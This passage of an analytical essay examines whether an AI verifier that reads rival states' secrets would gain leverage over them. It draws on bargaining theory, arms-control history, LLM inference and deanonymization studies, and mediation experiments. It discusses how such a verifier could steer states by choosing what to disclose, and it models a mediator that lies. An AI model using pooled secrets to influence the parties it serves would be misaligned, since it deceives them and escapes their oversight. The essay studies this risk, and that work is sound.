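# The information advantage of an AI verifier that sees every party's secrets

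## What an AI verifier would see and why rival states might accept one

An AI verifier is an AI system that examines the confidential data of the parties to an agreement and reports whether they are complying. The parties are states, or sometimes companies, that have signed the agreement and submit to the verifier. Each party wants proof that the others are not cheating, but will not show its own secrets to its rivals. A verifier could read everyone's secrets and tell the parties only whether each of them is complying.

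An AI verifier that sees every party's secrets would have an information advantage, because it would know things relevant to the parties' decisions that no single party knows. The worry is that this advantage would bring leverage, meaning the ability to change what a party does in a direction that the verifier, or whoever controls it, prefers. Whether that worry is sound depends partly on how much the verifier would have to see, which in turn depends on why rivals would agree to be inspected at all.

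### Why agreements between rivals need inspection

Rivals often fail to make agreements that would leave both of them better off. The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard explanation in 1995, using war as his example. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cause each side losses of 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to the first state and 0.3 to the second, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives the first state between 0.5 and 0.7. Some such split always exists because fighting causes losses, so the question is why states fight anyway.

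Private information is one of Fearon's explanations for war. Suppose the second state has secretly built better defences, so that the first would really win only three times in ten. The second state now expects 0.6 from a war and will refuse anything less. The first state still believes the old odds and holds out for at least 0.5. Those demands add up to 1.1, but there is only 1 to share. The second state could announce its new strength, but a weak state would make the same announcement if it brought a better deal, so the first has little reason to believe it. Showing the defences would prove the claim but also help the first state defeat them. Fearon also points to a commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain if it would later gain by breaking it.

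Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, extend the puzzle from war to weapons. Military spending came to about $2.7 trillion in 2016, and rivals who cut their forces in step could keep the same balance of power for less, yet they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman think the obvious reason, fear of secret cheating, cannot fully explain this, since a state can usually show that it is not arming by letting the other side look. They therefore ask why states so often refuse to do so.

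### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors see too much. An inspector who checks that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learns how to attack the base. Their model has two states that bargain over repeated rounds, one that may arm and one that monitors it. In each round, the arming state can pay a cost k to try to acquire a new weapon, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. The monitoring state learns of a success at once, but it detects a failed attempt only with probability τ, which measures how good the monitoring is. The arming state can raise τ by opening its sites and records.

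A viable deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most the deal can offer the arming state for complying. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and δ, a number below 1, discounts later rounds. The left side is the reward for complying, weighted by the chance that a cheater loses it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

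As an invented example, suppose λ is 0.1, k is 0.2, S is 2 and G is 10, with δ close enough to 1 to ignore. The right side of the inequality is then 0.8, and the left side reaches that value when τ is one third, so fairly loose monitoring is enough. If the weapon is worth twice as much (G = 20), τ has to rise to about 0.89, because a larger gain from cheating requires deeper inspection.

The security requirement limits how much inspection can reveal. A monitoring state that learned too much would rather exploit that knowledge, by attacking or by arming itself, than keep the deal. In the model, the value to the monitoring state of exploiting what it has learned, plus what the arming state could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming openly, must not exceed the total to be divided. Greater openness makes exploitation more valuable, so this requirement sets a maximum for τ, while the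 transparency requirement sets a minimum.

If the floor lies below the ceiling, the two states can choose from a range of inspections. If the floor lies above the ceiling, no level of openness will work, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure one state would endanger the other. The two states then arm or fight, although both would have preferred a deal.

Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit this pattern fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards without inspectors. They reached no agreement on armies and air forces, where only inspectors could have told a civilian aircraft factory from a military one. Britain was a leading opponent. Its Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the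 Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain feared exposing a weakness rather than a violation, and an honest state may have as much reason for that fear as a cheating one. Similar worries kept Saddam Hussein's Iraq from opening fully to weapons inspectors in the 1990s.

The 1963 test-ban treaty shows the same difficulty. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the treaty left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive verification. Negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles got around this difficulty by agreeing to narrower inspections. In the first round of talks, the United States had asked for inspections anywhere and at any time, but it then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal. Under the later version, a sensor at a missile factory showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical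 details of the permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman report that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the contests in which they found the trade-off, and the share of arming that the trade-off caused could be a good deal smaller. They conclude that the trade-off is common enough to explain a substantial portion of failures to control arms.

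They also suggest handing the inspection to a third party. In principle, a monitor with full access would avoid the trade-off by revealing only whether a state is complying. In practice, they add, a state may suspect the monitor of favouring the rival and hiding evidence of its cheating, or may expect the rival's spies to infiltrate it. Both doubts concern whom the monitor serves. Neither addresses what the monitor could do with its knowledge for its own purposes, which matters more when the monitor is a machine that reads everything than when it is a committee of human inspectors.

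### Proposals for an AI in the middle

The plainest design for such a verifier is an AI auditor for confidential monitoring, one of six technologies in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* by the research group Forethought. The auditor works in four steps.

- Two organisations jointly hire the auditor and agree on the questions it must answer about one of them.
- The auditor reviews all of that organisation's data and asks for anything that looks important and seems to be missing.
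- It writes a report with its conclusions on the agreed questions. The report also states how satisfied the auditor is that it had good access to the data and that nobody tried to distort its findings.
- Both organisations receive the report, and the inspected organisation's data disappears from the auditor's servers.

The second step sets this apart from a sensor at a factory gate, which measured one thing that both sides had agreed on in advance. The auditor has to read everything and choose what to ask for next, because a party that picks its own evidence will leave out whatever incriminates it. The inspected party might also stage a false set of records, which is why the third step includes a statement about access. Forethought suggests that developers start with a prototype that tries to tell a real data environment from a counterfeit one.

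Forethought rates the AI auditor as technologically difficult because the really useful versions may need very high reliability. It expects the first uses to be in more ordinary settings, such as legal discovery, financial audits and supply chains. More ambitious versions would let the parties check that the hardware runs the agreed program and keeps no data. Robot inspectors might one day walk through offices and interview employees.

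In the audit as sketched, one side opens its files and the other gets an answer. Two rival states would be unlikely to accept that, because each would want the other inspected on equal terms. A single auditor that served both would hold two sets of state secrets, at least until it deleted one. Forethought's separate sketch of an AI negotiator goes further, with a neutral mediator that hears private information from every side and searches for a deal they would all accept.

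An AI system might enforce agreements as well as check them. Contracts within a country hold because the state punishes whoever breaks them, but rival powers have no such authority above them. An AI enforcer that could detect and punish cheating, and could safely receive each side's private information, would weaken both of Fearon's causes of war, because it could find the bargain that secrecy conceals and hold the parties to it. It would also need an extraordinary amount of trust, since the parties would be handing it weapons, and any method of checking the enforcer would itself need checking. A verifier needs less trust because it has no weapons and punishes nobody. Any power it has must come through what it tells the parties.

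### How an AI inspector differs from a human one

Human inspectors check only a sample of the evidence because they have a few days on site and limited hours for paperwork, and the inspected state knows this. An AI system can run many copies in parallel and read every log, invoice and message it receives. This helps it catch cheating, but it also means the system takes in a great deal of information unrelated to the question it is there to answer.

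Memory is harder to compare, but the machine may have the advantage. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that human inspectors perceive broadly and can later recall whatever they happened to see, while computer code can be designed to remember and transmit only what the job requires. Both sides can inspect every byte of that code. This guarantee is strongest for short, fixed programs. The kind of auditor Forethought describes would contain a large trained model, and nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its billions of weights. Unless its designers prevent it, such a system can also keep an exact record of what it reads and compare one state's files with another's line by line, which no human can do reliably from memory.

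An AI verifier can also be copied. A human inspector who changes sides takes only what they remember and perhaps some notes, but anyone who steals a running AI verifier gets everything it has stored and can question the copy for as long as they like. Confidential computing, which runs a program in protected hardware so that the machine's owner cannot read the data inside, offers some defence. Harack doubts that present versions would stop a determined great power. An AI system has no home country, but the people who trained it do, which may give other states a reason to distrust it.

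### US-China talks in late 2026

No such verifier exists. The United States and China, the two states most often considered in proposals for AI agreements, have started to talk about AI risk, but so far about more modest steps. Their Washington summit in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*), but the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

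After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The same report, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), describes new American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that week. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military promise will work. The promise would be hard to verify because satellite images cannot show whether a person or a program approved a strike, and the records that would show this are among the last that either military would share with the other.

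None of these steps involves inspection. An incident channel carries only what each government chooses to send. Verification is still at the research stage, although interest in it has grown. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo argues that verification technology would let both countries do so without naive trust. On November 24, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how governance goals could become concrete claims that somebody can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding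 arrangements that both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

The closest working precedent Harack describes is a much smaller demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The participants inspected a piece of code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. The stakes for both the code and the data were far lower than they would be in an arms treaty.

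### Two states and a limit on training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust one another. A simplified version of it is a convenient example.

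States A and B promise that neither will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. They ask an AI verifier only whether each state has kept to the limit. To answer, the verifier reads both states' chip inventories, purchase orders, electricity records and data-centre logs.

The verifier finds a shortage in A's records. A has let the world believe that it owns a large stock of advanced chips, but about a third of them never arrived or do not work. Nothing in the agreement forbids this, and A has told no one about the shortage.

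The verifier learns from B's records that B has a computing centre it never declared. B's military uses it for planning and simulation, and as far as the logs show, nobody has trained a large model there. The agreement is vague about whether B should have listed the site. B could start a forbidden training run there within weeks.

A knows about the shortage, B knows about the centre, and only the verifier knows about both. It can therefore infer something neither government has worked out, which is that B would pull ahead of A if the agreement collapsed, and sooner than either expects. B might leave the agreement if it learned how weak A is, and A might leave first if it learned about the centre. The verifier can truthfully report that both states have kept to the limit without revealing any of this, but it could also say more.

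### The argument in premises

The argument that a verifier would have power over the parties has five premises. It concerns what the verifier could do. The verifier's actual behavior would depend on how its developers trained it and who controls it.

1. *Verification needs deep access.* To rule out a secret training run, the verifier must read far more than the parties' declarations. The section on dividing the information among separate compartments tests this, by asking how much of the checking could be done with narrow slices of data or with none.
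2. *Access pools the parties' secrets.* A's shortage and B's centre end up in the same system. Compartments might prevent this, and the section on deleting the data after each inspection asks whether a pool that has formed can be emptied again.
3. *The pool exceeds what any party knows.* The next section tests this premise by looking at what a verifier could infer from facts that mean little apart.
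4. *The verifier has discretion over what it says.* A strict enough reporting rule, fixing what the verifier says for each thing it may find, would remove the discretion. The section on mediators asks whether a verifier under such a rule could still be useful, and the two after it examine how much room remains in choosing what to report and when.
5. *The parties act on what the verifier says.* They might instead discount it, as people discount other statements they cannot check. The sections on advice whose grounds the verifier cannot show, and on threats and deference, test how far the parties would follow.

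If all five hold, the verifier has leverage, meaning it can change what A or B does by choosing among the things it may say. The section on past inspectors and go-betweens tests that conclusion against cases where people held rival states' secrets and had to decide what to do with them.

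## What the verifier could learn by combining the parties' secrets

The verifier has an information advantage only if the two states' combined records reveal something neither state knows. An invented example about chip exports shows that this can happen even when each state's records are complete and in order.

### A comparison that reveals smuggling

Suppose state A makes advanced AI chips and state B may buy them only under licence. A has licensed either 40,000 or 55,000 chips for B, and B holds either 40,000 or 55,000. That gives four possible situations.

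| | B holds 40,000 | B holds 55,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **A licensed 40,000** | The records match | Someone smuggled 15,000 chips |
| **A licensed 55,000** | 15,000 chips never arrived | The records match |

In fact A has licensed 40,000 chips and B holds 55,000. A knows only its row, and its export records would look the same if nobody had smuggled anything. B knows only its column, and its customs officers recorded all 55,000 chips as licensed imports because smugglers had forged the papers for 15,000 of them. The verifier sees both numbers, so it can subtract them and find that 15,000 chips were smuggled. If the records include serial numbers, it can also identify the third-country dealer who bought the smuggled chips from A's exporters.

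Economists describe such cases with information partitions. An observer's partition sorts the possible situations into groups, and the observer cannot tell apart situations in the same group. A's groups are the rows of the table and B's are the columns. One observer is better informed than another if each of its groups fits inside one of the other's. The verifier's groups are single cells, which fit inside both rows and columns, so it is better informed than either state. Neither A nor B is better informed than the other, because each can make a distinction that the other cannot.

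### Blackwell's comparison

Partitions suit exact records, but much of a verifier's evidence would be noisy, such as a power reading that fits several kinds of computation. The statistician David Blackwell extended the comparison to noisy evidence in the early 1950s. A source of evidence Q is a "garbling" of another source P if somebody who had only P could imitate Q by adding noise or leaving things out. In symbols, let P(x|w) be the chance that source P gives signal x in situation w. Q is a garbling of P if there are fixed probabilities g(y|x), the same in every situation, such that

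Q(y|w) = Σₓ g(y|x) P(x|w)

Blackwell's theorem, as restated in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026), says that an information source Q is a garbling of another source P exactly when every Bayesian decision maker can do at least as well with P as with Q, whatever the decision. A Bayesian decision maker updates beliefs by the rules of probability and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), observing X and Y together is more informative than observing X alone, which is the case that matters for a verifier. A verifier that holds data from states A and B can always ignore B's data and decide as A would have.

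Suppose A must decide whether to open a smuggling investigation, and the four situations are equally likely. Investigating lowers A's payoff by 1, and catching smugglers raises it by 3. With only its own records, A investigates whenever it has licensed 40,000 chips. Half of those investigations find nothing, so A's average gain over the four situations is 0.25. With both sets of records, A would investigate only when there was smuggling to find, and its average gain would be 0.5. B's records would not increase A's average gain from a decision that does not depend on B's stock.

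A verdict of "complying" or "not complying" is a garbling of the verifier's evidence. A party that knows only its own data and the verdict therefore can't be better informed than the verifier, as long as the verifier has all of that party's data.

The theorem covers a single decision maker. *Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025) shows that when members of a group learn from one another, a source can be more informative in Blackwell's sense without being better for all of them. The theorem therefore supports a claim about what the verifier would know, but it doesn't establish whether the parties would be better off if the verifier told them.

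### Knowing who is mistaken about whom

The verifier could learn three kinds of things from the combined secrets. The first is plain facts about each party, such as A's shortage of working chips in the example of the training limit, which B's spies might also discover. The second is facts that emerge only when the parties' records are compared, such as the smuggling. Either state would need the other's records to discover these. The third is which parties are mistaken about each other. For example, the verifier might see from B's plans that B assumes A has plenty of working chips.

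Knowledge of such mistakes matters most in a crisis, because mistakes about strength can make bargaining fail, as in Fearon's example. To put that example in general terms, let p₁ be the first state's estimate of its own chance of winning a war, and p₂ the second state's estimate of that same chance. Let c₁ and c₂ be what each would lose by fighting. The first state will accept no less than p₁ − c₁, and the second no less than 1 − p₂ − c₂. Both demands fit into a total of 1 only if

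p₁ − p₂ ≤ c₁ + c₂

In the earlier example, the estimates were 0.6 and 0.3. They differed by 0.3, which was more than the losses of 0.2, so the governments couldn't reach a deal. Each government knows its own estimate but has to guess the other's. A verifier that had read both states' plans would know both estimates. While each government still thought the other was bluffing, the verifier could foresee that the talks would fail.

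The verifier would also know which secrets would change the outcome if revealed. If the first state learned of its rival's hidden defences, its estimate would fall to 0.3 and a deal would become possible. An agreement may also depend on other mistakes, such as B's about A's chips, going uncorrected. A government usually has months to test its guesses about a rival, but in a crisis it may have to act on them within days, and the verifier could be the only one that knows they are wrong.

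To learn what a government believes, the verifier needs unusually deep access, because it must see the government's estimates and plans, which a check on chips would not normally include. It might infer some beliefs from what the government buys or where it builds, but with much less certainty than it could count chips.

### Collateral inference

A party would find it hard to limit all this by handing over only the data that the compliance question requires, because that data can also reveal other things, a problem called collateral inference. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the problem for an imagined agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. A series of bare confirmations about chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst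 who combined these with data on power consumption, satellite images, hiring and publications might work out a laboratory's development schedule, or how quickly the state could mobilise its computing in an emergency.

Even sensor readings that contain no text can reveal a lot. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose power meters and similar sensors in data centres as one way to check that declared computing adds up to the expected total. But *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an earlier attack that identified a model's family and settings from a chip's power and temperature readings. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information and centralise information and power.

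Daley argues that better analysis can lead states to supply less data. A state that fears collateral inference restricts what it hands over, which leaves the monitor less sure that the state is complying. Better software recovers some of that certainty from the remaining data, but also makes it harder to tell what else someone could infer from that data. The inspected state then assumes the worst about anything it releases, including what future systems might extract from stored copies, while the monitoring state asks for more access to settle its doubts. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use the same doubts to demand a stricter standard of proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and so renews the inspected state's fear of collateral inference.

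Better analysis lowers both of the limits on inspection described earlier, the least data a monitor needs and the most a state can safely release. This loop therefore makes agreement harder only if the second limit falls faster than the first. Daley gives reasons why this could happen but no measurements, and the answer probably differs between types of data, such as power readings and training code. Either way, the parties may give less data to a verifier known for clever inference.

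### Experiments on inference by language models

How much an AI system could infer from pooled secrets is partly an empirical question, but researchers have studied it little. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks from language models, found that only 5.8% of published work in the field dealt with inferring things that the data do not state. The existing experiments use internet posts and invented companies rather than state secrets.

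In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight personal attributes, including location, age and income. The researchers had spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles by hand. The best model's first guess matched their labels about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost. In one example, a writer complained about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and GPT-4 named the city. Anonymisation software did not reliably prevent such inferences. The study could show that a model matched a careful reader, but not that it found things a careful reader would miss, because people had made the labels from largely the same comments.

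Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can piece together a fact that no single document contains. They trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about how far unnamed cities were from well-known ones, including one city that appeared only as "City 50337". The trained model could identify that city as Paris and answer questions about its food. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models learning complicated patterns. Still, a verifier trained on the parties' data could learn conclusions that appear in none of the files and retain them after the files are deleted.

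Both studies used models that are now old. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models with greater general capability infer personal details from images more accurately, so current systems probably do better.

The closest thing to a test of pooled records is a matching experiment in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on the forum Hacker News, and removed names and links from the forum accounts. Their system then tried to find each owner's account among about 89,000. Language models summarised each account, and a similarity search picked the 100 most likely candidates for each profile. The models then chose one candidate or none and rated their confidence.

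When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% of the answers given were right, the system found 45% of the true matches. An older statistical method found 0.1%, and the similarity search alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from the models' reasoning about the shortlist. Lermen and colleagues think the models relied on clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise, but made looking for them cheaper.

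Matching was much easier when the records overlapped more. In a second test, the researchers split Reddit users' film discussions into two profiles and tried to reunite them. With the threshold set so that 90% of its matches were correct, the system found 3% of users whose profiles had only one film in common and 48% of those whose profiles shared ten or more. Two states' records of the same chip trade might overlap a great deal. But every profile in these tests had a true match in the pool, and the LinkedIn users had openly linked their accounts before the researchers removed the links, so they had been less careful than smugglers would be.

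*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a few identifying details and assembles a profile from public traces. The paper reports factual accuracy above 90%, within ten minutes and for less than $3. It also illustrates how posts that are harmless separately can identify someone when combined. A person posts a conference acceptance email with the name blacked out and mentions that it is their first paper. In another post, they praise the food near campus and show a city that has only one university. Combining these details with the conference's public list of accepted papers reveals the person's name.

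Such results can make a model look better informed than it is. In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) had four language models and two versions of a purpose-built program read the public records of sixteen invented companies. Each reader answered 128 questions about the companies' private affairs. For 56 of the questions, no reader gave a right answer about any company. Many of the right answers to other questions were only good guesses. For example, most companies are not about to be acquired, so "no" is usually correct even though companies do not announce it. Even when a model gave a right answer with an accurate quotation, the quotation often failed to establish the answer. This happened in 35 of 54 cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 42 of 156 for Mistral Medium 3.5.

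A verifier with full access would avoid part of this problem. The questions that no reader attempted were about things like total debt, ultimate ownership and months of cash remaining, which a company records in its internal files. When Al Ameen added 64 articles that stated some of the missing facts, each language model answered about 200 to 250 more questions correctly. A verifier that received only narrow compliance data would be in a position closer to that of the original readers. It might present an educated guess about a secret programme as a finding, and the parties could not easily tell the difference.

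### False and missing data

So far we have assumed that the verifier has all of A's and B's data, but both states have reasons to withhold or falsify it. If B's government suspected that some of its chips had been imported illegally, it could report a stock of 40,000 to match A's records. But it would have to guess A's figure, and a wrong guess would leave a mismatch. Comparing records therefore works best when a state cannot see the record it has to match. It cannot detect a computing centre that appears in no record, or a false entry in a record that only one party keeps.

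No record can fully settle how much a state wants a deal or what it would accept. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit on bargaining over such matters in 1983. In their model, a seller and a buyer each know privately what an object is worth to them. Neither value gives any clue to the other, and nobody knows in advance which is higher. No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

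- Each side does best by reporting its value truthfully.
- Each side takes part willingly.
- No outsider has to add money.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

Suppose each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An ideal procedure would complete a trade whenever the buyer's value was higher than the seller's, which happens half the time. But a buyer who would pay 0.8 has a reason to claim less to get a lower price, and the seller has a reason to claim more. The best procedure that meets the first three conditions completes a trade only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 above the seller's, which happens about 28% of the time. The lost trades are the ones with the least to gain, so the two sides still obtain about 84% of the possible benefit.

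States in a dispute have the same motive to misreport, even though they are not trading a single object. Under the theorem, a procedure can still make truthful answers the best policy if it gives up some worthwhile deals. The theorem also does not cover facts that the verifier can check for itself. A verifier that could read the cabinet minutes in which a government fixed its lowest acceptable offer would not need to ask what that offer was, but a government that expected the verifier to read its minutes would stop recording such decisions.

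Governments also know things that the verifier does not. Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence, which includes informants, hacking and intercepted communications, as a separate layer of verification that a state may be able to use without the other state's consent. A state would often refuse to share this material with a verifier for fear of exposing its sources. Daley adds that safeguards on the inspection cannot limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. A would therefore know its own secrets, the verifier's report and whatever its spies had learned about B, while the verifier would know what A and B had chosen to submit. Each would know things the other did not, so by Blackwell's test neither is better informed overall, although the verifier may know much more about particular questions.

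### Where the verifier would be ahead

An AI verifier is most likely to be the best-informed actor in world politics on activities that are hard to hide and leave matching records in more than one place, such as chip sales, electricity use and large training runs. It could check each state's figures against the other's, which neither government could do without stealing its rival's files. It would probably also know best how the two sides compare in computing, how long each would need to catch up if the agreement ended, and which of them had misjudged this.

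The description fits military forces outside the agreement less well. The verifier would learn about those forces only through collateral inference, while intelligence agencies have watched them for decades. It would also know little about states that had not signed, apart from their trade with signatories. The description fits intentions worst, because leaders may not have decided what they would do in a crisis, and then their files would contain no decision for the verifier to find.

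An information advantage limited to AI computing could still matter a lot. States would accept inspection of their AI computing only if they thought such computing might decide their rivalry, so the verifier's advantage would be largest on a subject both governments considered vital.

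## Why a useful mediator must keep some things from the parties

One way to prevent a verifier from exploiting its information advantage is to make it tell both states everything it finds. In the example of the training limit, that would mean telling B about A's chip shortage, which might lead B to leave the agreement. Game theorists have studied a similar problem in mediators who hear each side in confidence and make recommendations they cannot enforce. This work suggests that mediators are sometimes useful only because they conceal information.

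### A mediator with no power to enforce

The central model comes from Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*. Two players dispute a territory, and each is either strong or weak but knows only its own strength. The numbers here are from a simplified version used in an experiment by Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*. Each player has an even chance of being strong. The territory is worth 100, but war reduces its value to 70. If the players fight, two of equal strength get 35 each, while a strong player takes all 70 from a weak one.

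Without any information about its opponent, a strong player expects 52.5 from a war, the average of 70 and 35, so it will refuse an equal split even though a war would waste 30. Mediation then takes three steps.

1. Each player privately tells the mediator whether it is strong or weak. It may lie.
2. The mediator applies a rule that both players know in advance, shown in the table.
3. Each player accepts or refuses the proposal, and they fight unless both accept.

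| What the players report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 for the strong player with probability 5/8, and 50–50 with probability 3/8 |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 with probability 1/2, and otherwise gives up, so that they fight |

If everyone tells the truth and accepts the mediator's proposals, war happens only when both players are strong and the mediator gives up. Both players are strong in a quarter of all pairs, and the mediator gives up on half of those, so peace holds 87.5% of the time.

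The mediator sometimes has to give up when both players claim to be strong, because otherwise weak players would lie. An honest weak player gets 50 against a weak opponent and an average of 37.5 against a strong one, or 43.75 overall. A weak player that pretends to be strong gets an average of 62.5 against a weak opponent. Against a strong one, it gets 50 half the time and otherwise loses a war and gets nothing. Its overall average is also 43.75, so it gains nothing by lying. If the mediator always proposed 50–50 to two players who claimed to be strong, a weak player that lied would average 56.25.

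### Why hiding weakness keeps the peace

A strong player that receives a 50–50 proposal can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. Against a strong opponent it should accept, because a war would bring only 35. Against a weak one it should fight for 70. Let q be the chance that a player is strong, a the chance that two strong players get the 50–50 proposal, and m the chance that a mixed pair gets it. The strong player accepts only if

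q × a × (50 − 35) ≥ (1 − q) × m × (70 − 50)

The left side is what the strong player gains by accepting when the opponent is strong, and the right side is what it loses by accepting when the opponent is weak. With q = 1/2, a = 1/2 and m = 3/8, both sides equal 3.75, so the strong player is just willing to accept.

If the mediator revealed each player's strength, a strong player would never accept less than 70 against a weak one. Weak players would then be more tempted to pretend to be strong, and the mediator would have to deter them by letting four-fifths of strong pairs go to war instead of half. The overall risk of war would be 20%, which is also the lowest the players could achieve by telling each other the truth directly. Hiding weakness reduces it to 12.5%.

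An arbitrator, who can enforce a settlement once the players have agreed to take part, does no better than a mediator. The best arbitrator would give a strong player 62.5 every time it faced a weak one. If a mediator always proposed 62.5, the strong player would realise that its opponent was weak and fight for 70. But a mediator can propose 70 five times in eight and 50 otherwise, which also averages 62.5. The strong player accepts both proposals, because it cannot tell from an offer of 50 whether its opponent is strong or weak. Hörner and colleagues prove that arbitrators and mediators are equally good at preventing war throughout their model.

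Concealment does not always help. If only a third of players are strong, a strong player would refuse a 50–50 proposal because its opponent is too likely to be weak. The best mediator then reveals each player's strength, and direct talks could in theory do as well.

### The optimal mediator in a laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested the model on 144 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. Participants played for money in pairs that changed every round. In some rounds they sent messages directly to each other before making demands. In others they reported to a computer that applied the optimal rule, and they could see the rule on a screen throughout. In a third set of rounds another participant acted as mediator and was free to choose between proposing 50–50, proposing 70–30 in favour of either player, and giving up. These are the results when half the players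 were strong.

| | Weak players who told the truth | Pairs that kept the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | 31% | 57% |
| Human mediator | 38% | 50% |
| Computer mediator | 57% | 55% |
| Computer mediator, in theory | 100% | 87.5% |

Confidentiality made weak players more honest, as the theory predicts, but it did not make peace more common. In the sessions where a third of the players were strong, the computer raised truthfulness among weak players from 30% to 64%, while the peace rate was 46%, compared with 49% with direct messages.

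When half the players were strong, the extra wars under the computer mediator had two main causes. Many weak players still claimed to be strong, so the computer gave up more often, and strong players who had reported honestly refused more than a third of the 50–50 proposals they received.

Those refusals were reasonable, because the optimal rule leaves a strong player exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting, and any lying makes fighting the better choice. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, a strong player with a 50–50 proposal expects about 50.3 from a war instead of 50. Once it expects other strong players to refuse as well, accepting gains it nothing. If all strong players refused the equal split, peace would fall to about 56% even if everybody told the truth. Better strategists would still refuse, because refusing is the best response to a small amount of lying.

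States have more at stake than students but less practice, since no two governments go through the same crisis twenty times. Casella and colleagues suggest changing the rule so that honest players strictly prefer to accept. In theory, this would make peace slightly less likely, but the rule would still work if some players lied. Other experiments are more encouraging, at least under some conditions. In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) found that mediation led to more truthful reports and moderately higher payoffs in a game where only one side had a secret. In *When Does Mediation Work?*, Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux report preliminary results from a different bargaining game, in which mediation did not systematically increase agreements except among people who trusted the mediator. Those people may also be easier to reach agreement with, so trust may not be the cause.

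### A mediator that wants only peace

The mediator in this model sometimes lets two strong players fight even though both would accept an equal split. In *Which Side Are You On?*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd objects that no real mediator who wanted to prevent war would do that, and he calls the mediator in such models an "automaton". In his own 2003 model, the mediator chooses what to say after learning something, and he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about how useful a mediator is.

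Suppose state A holds a territory worth 100, and state B may fight for it. A would win a war with probability 0.4, and fighting would cost it 10. B is equally likely to be resolute, in which case war would cost it 10, or irresolute, in which case war would cost it 50. These costs are adapted from Fey and Ramsay (2010), *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*. A resolute B will accept no less than 50, while an irresolute B will accept 10. A can safely keep 50, or it can demand 90 and risk a war with a resolute B that would leave A with 30 on average. If A doesn't know which type B is, it expects 60 from the risky demand, so it makes that demand and there is a war half the time.

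Suppose a mediator has its own information about B, which is right 80% of the time. If A believes a report that B is resolute, A makes the safe offer. If A believes a report that B is irresolute, A demands 90, and there is a 20% chance that the report is wrong and B fights. An honest mediator that A believed would reduce the overall risk of war from 50% to 10%.

But a mediator that wants only peace has a reason to lie. When its information suggests that B is irresolute, telling the truth creates a 20% risk of war that lying would avoid, so the mediator always calls B resolute. A knows the mediator wants only peace and expects it to say this, so A ignores the report and the risk of war stays at 50%.

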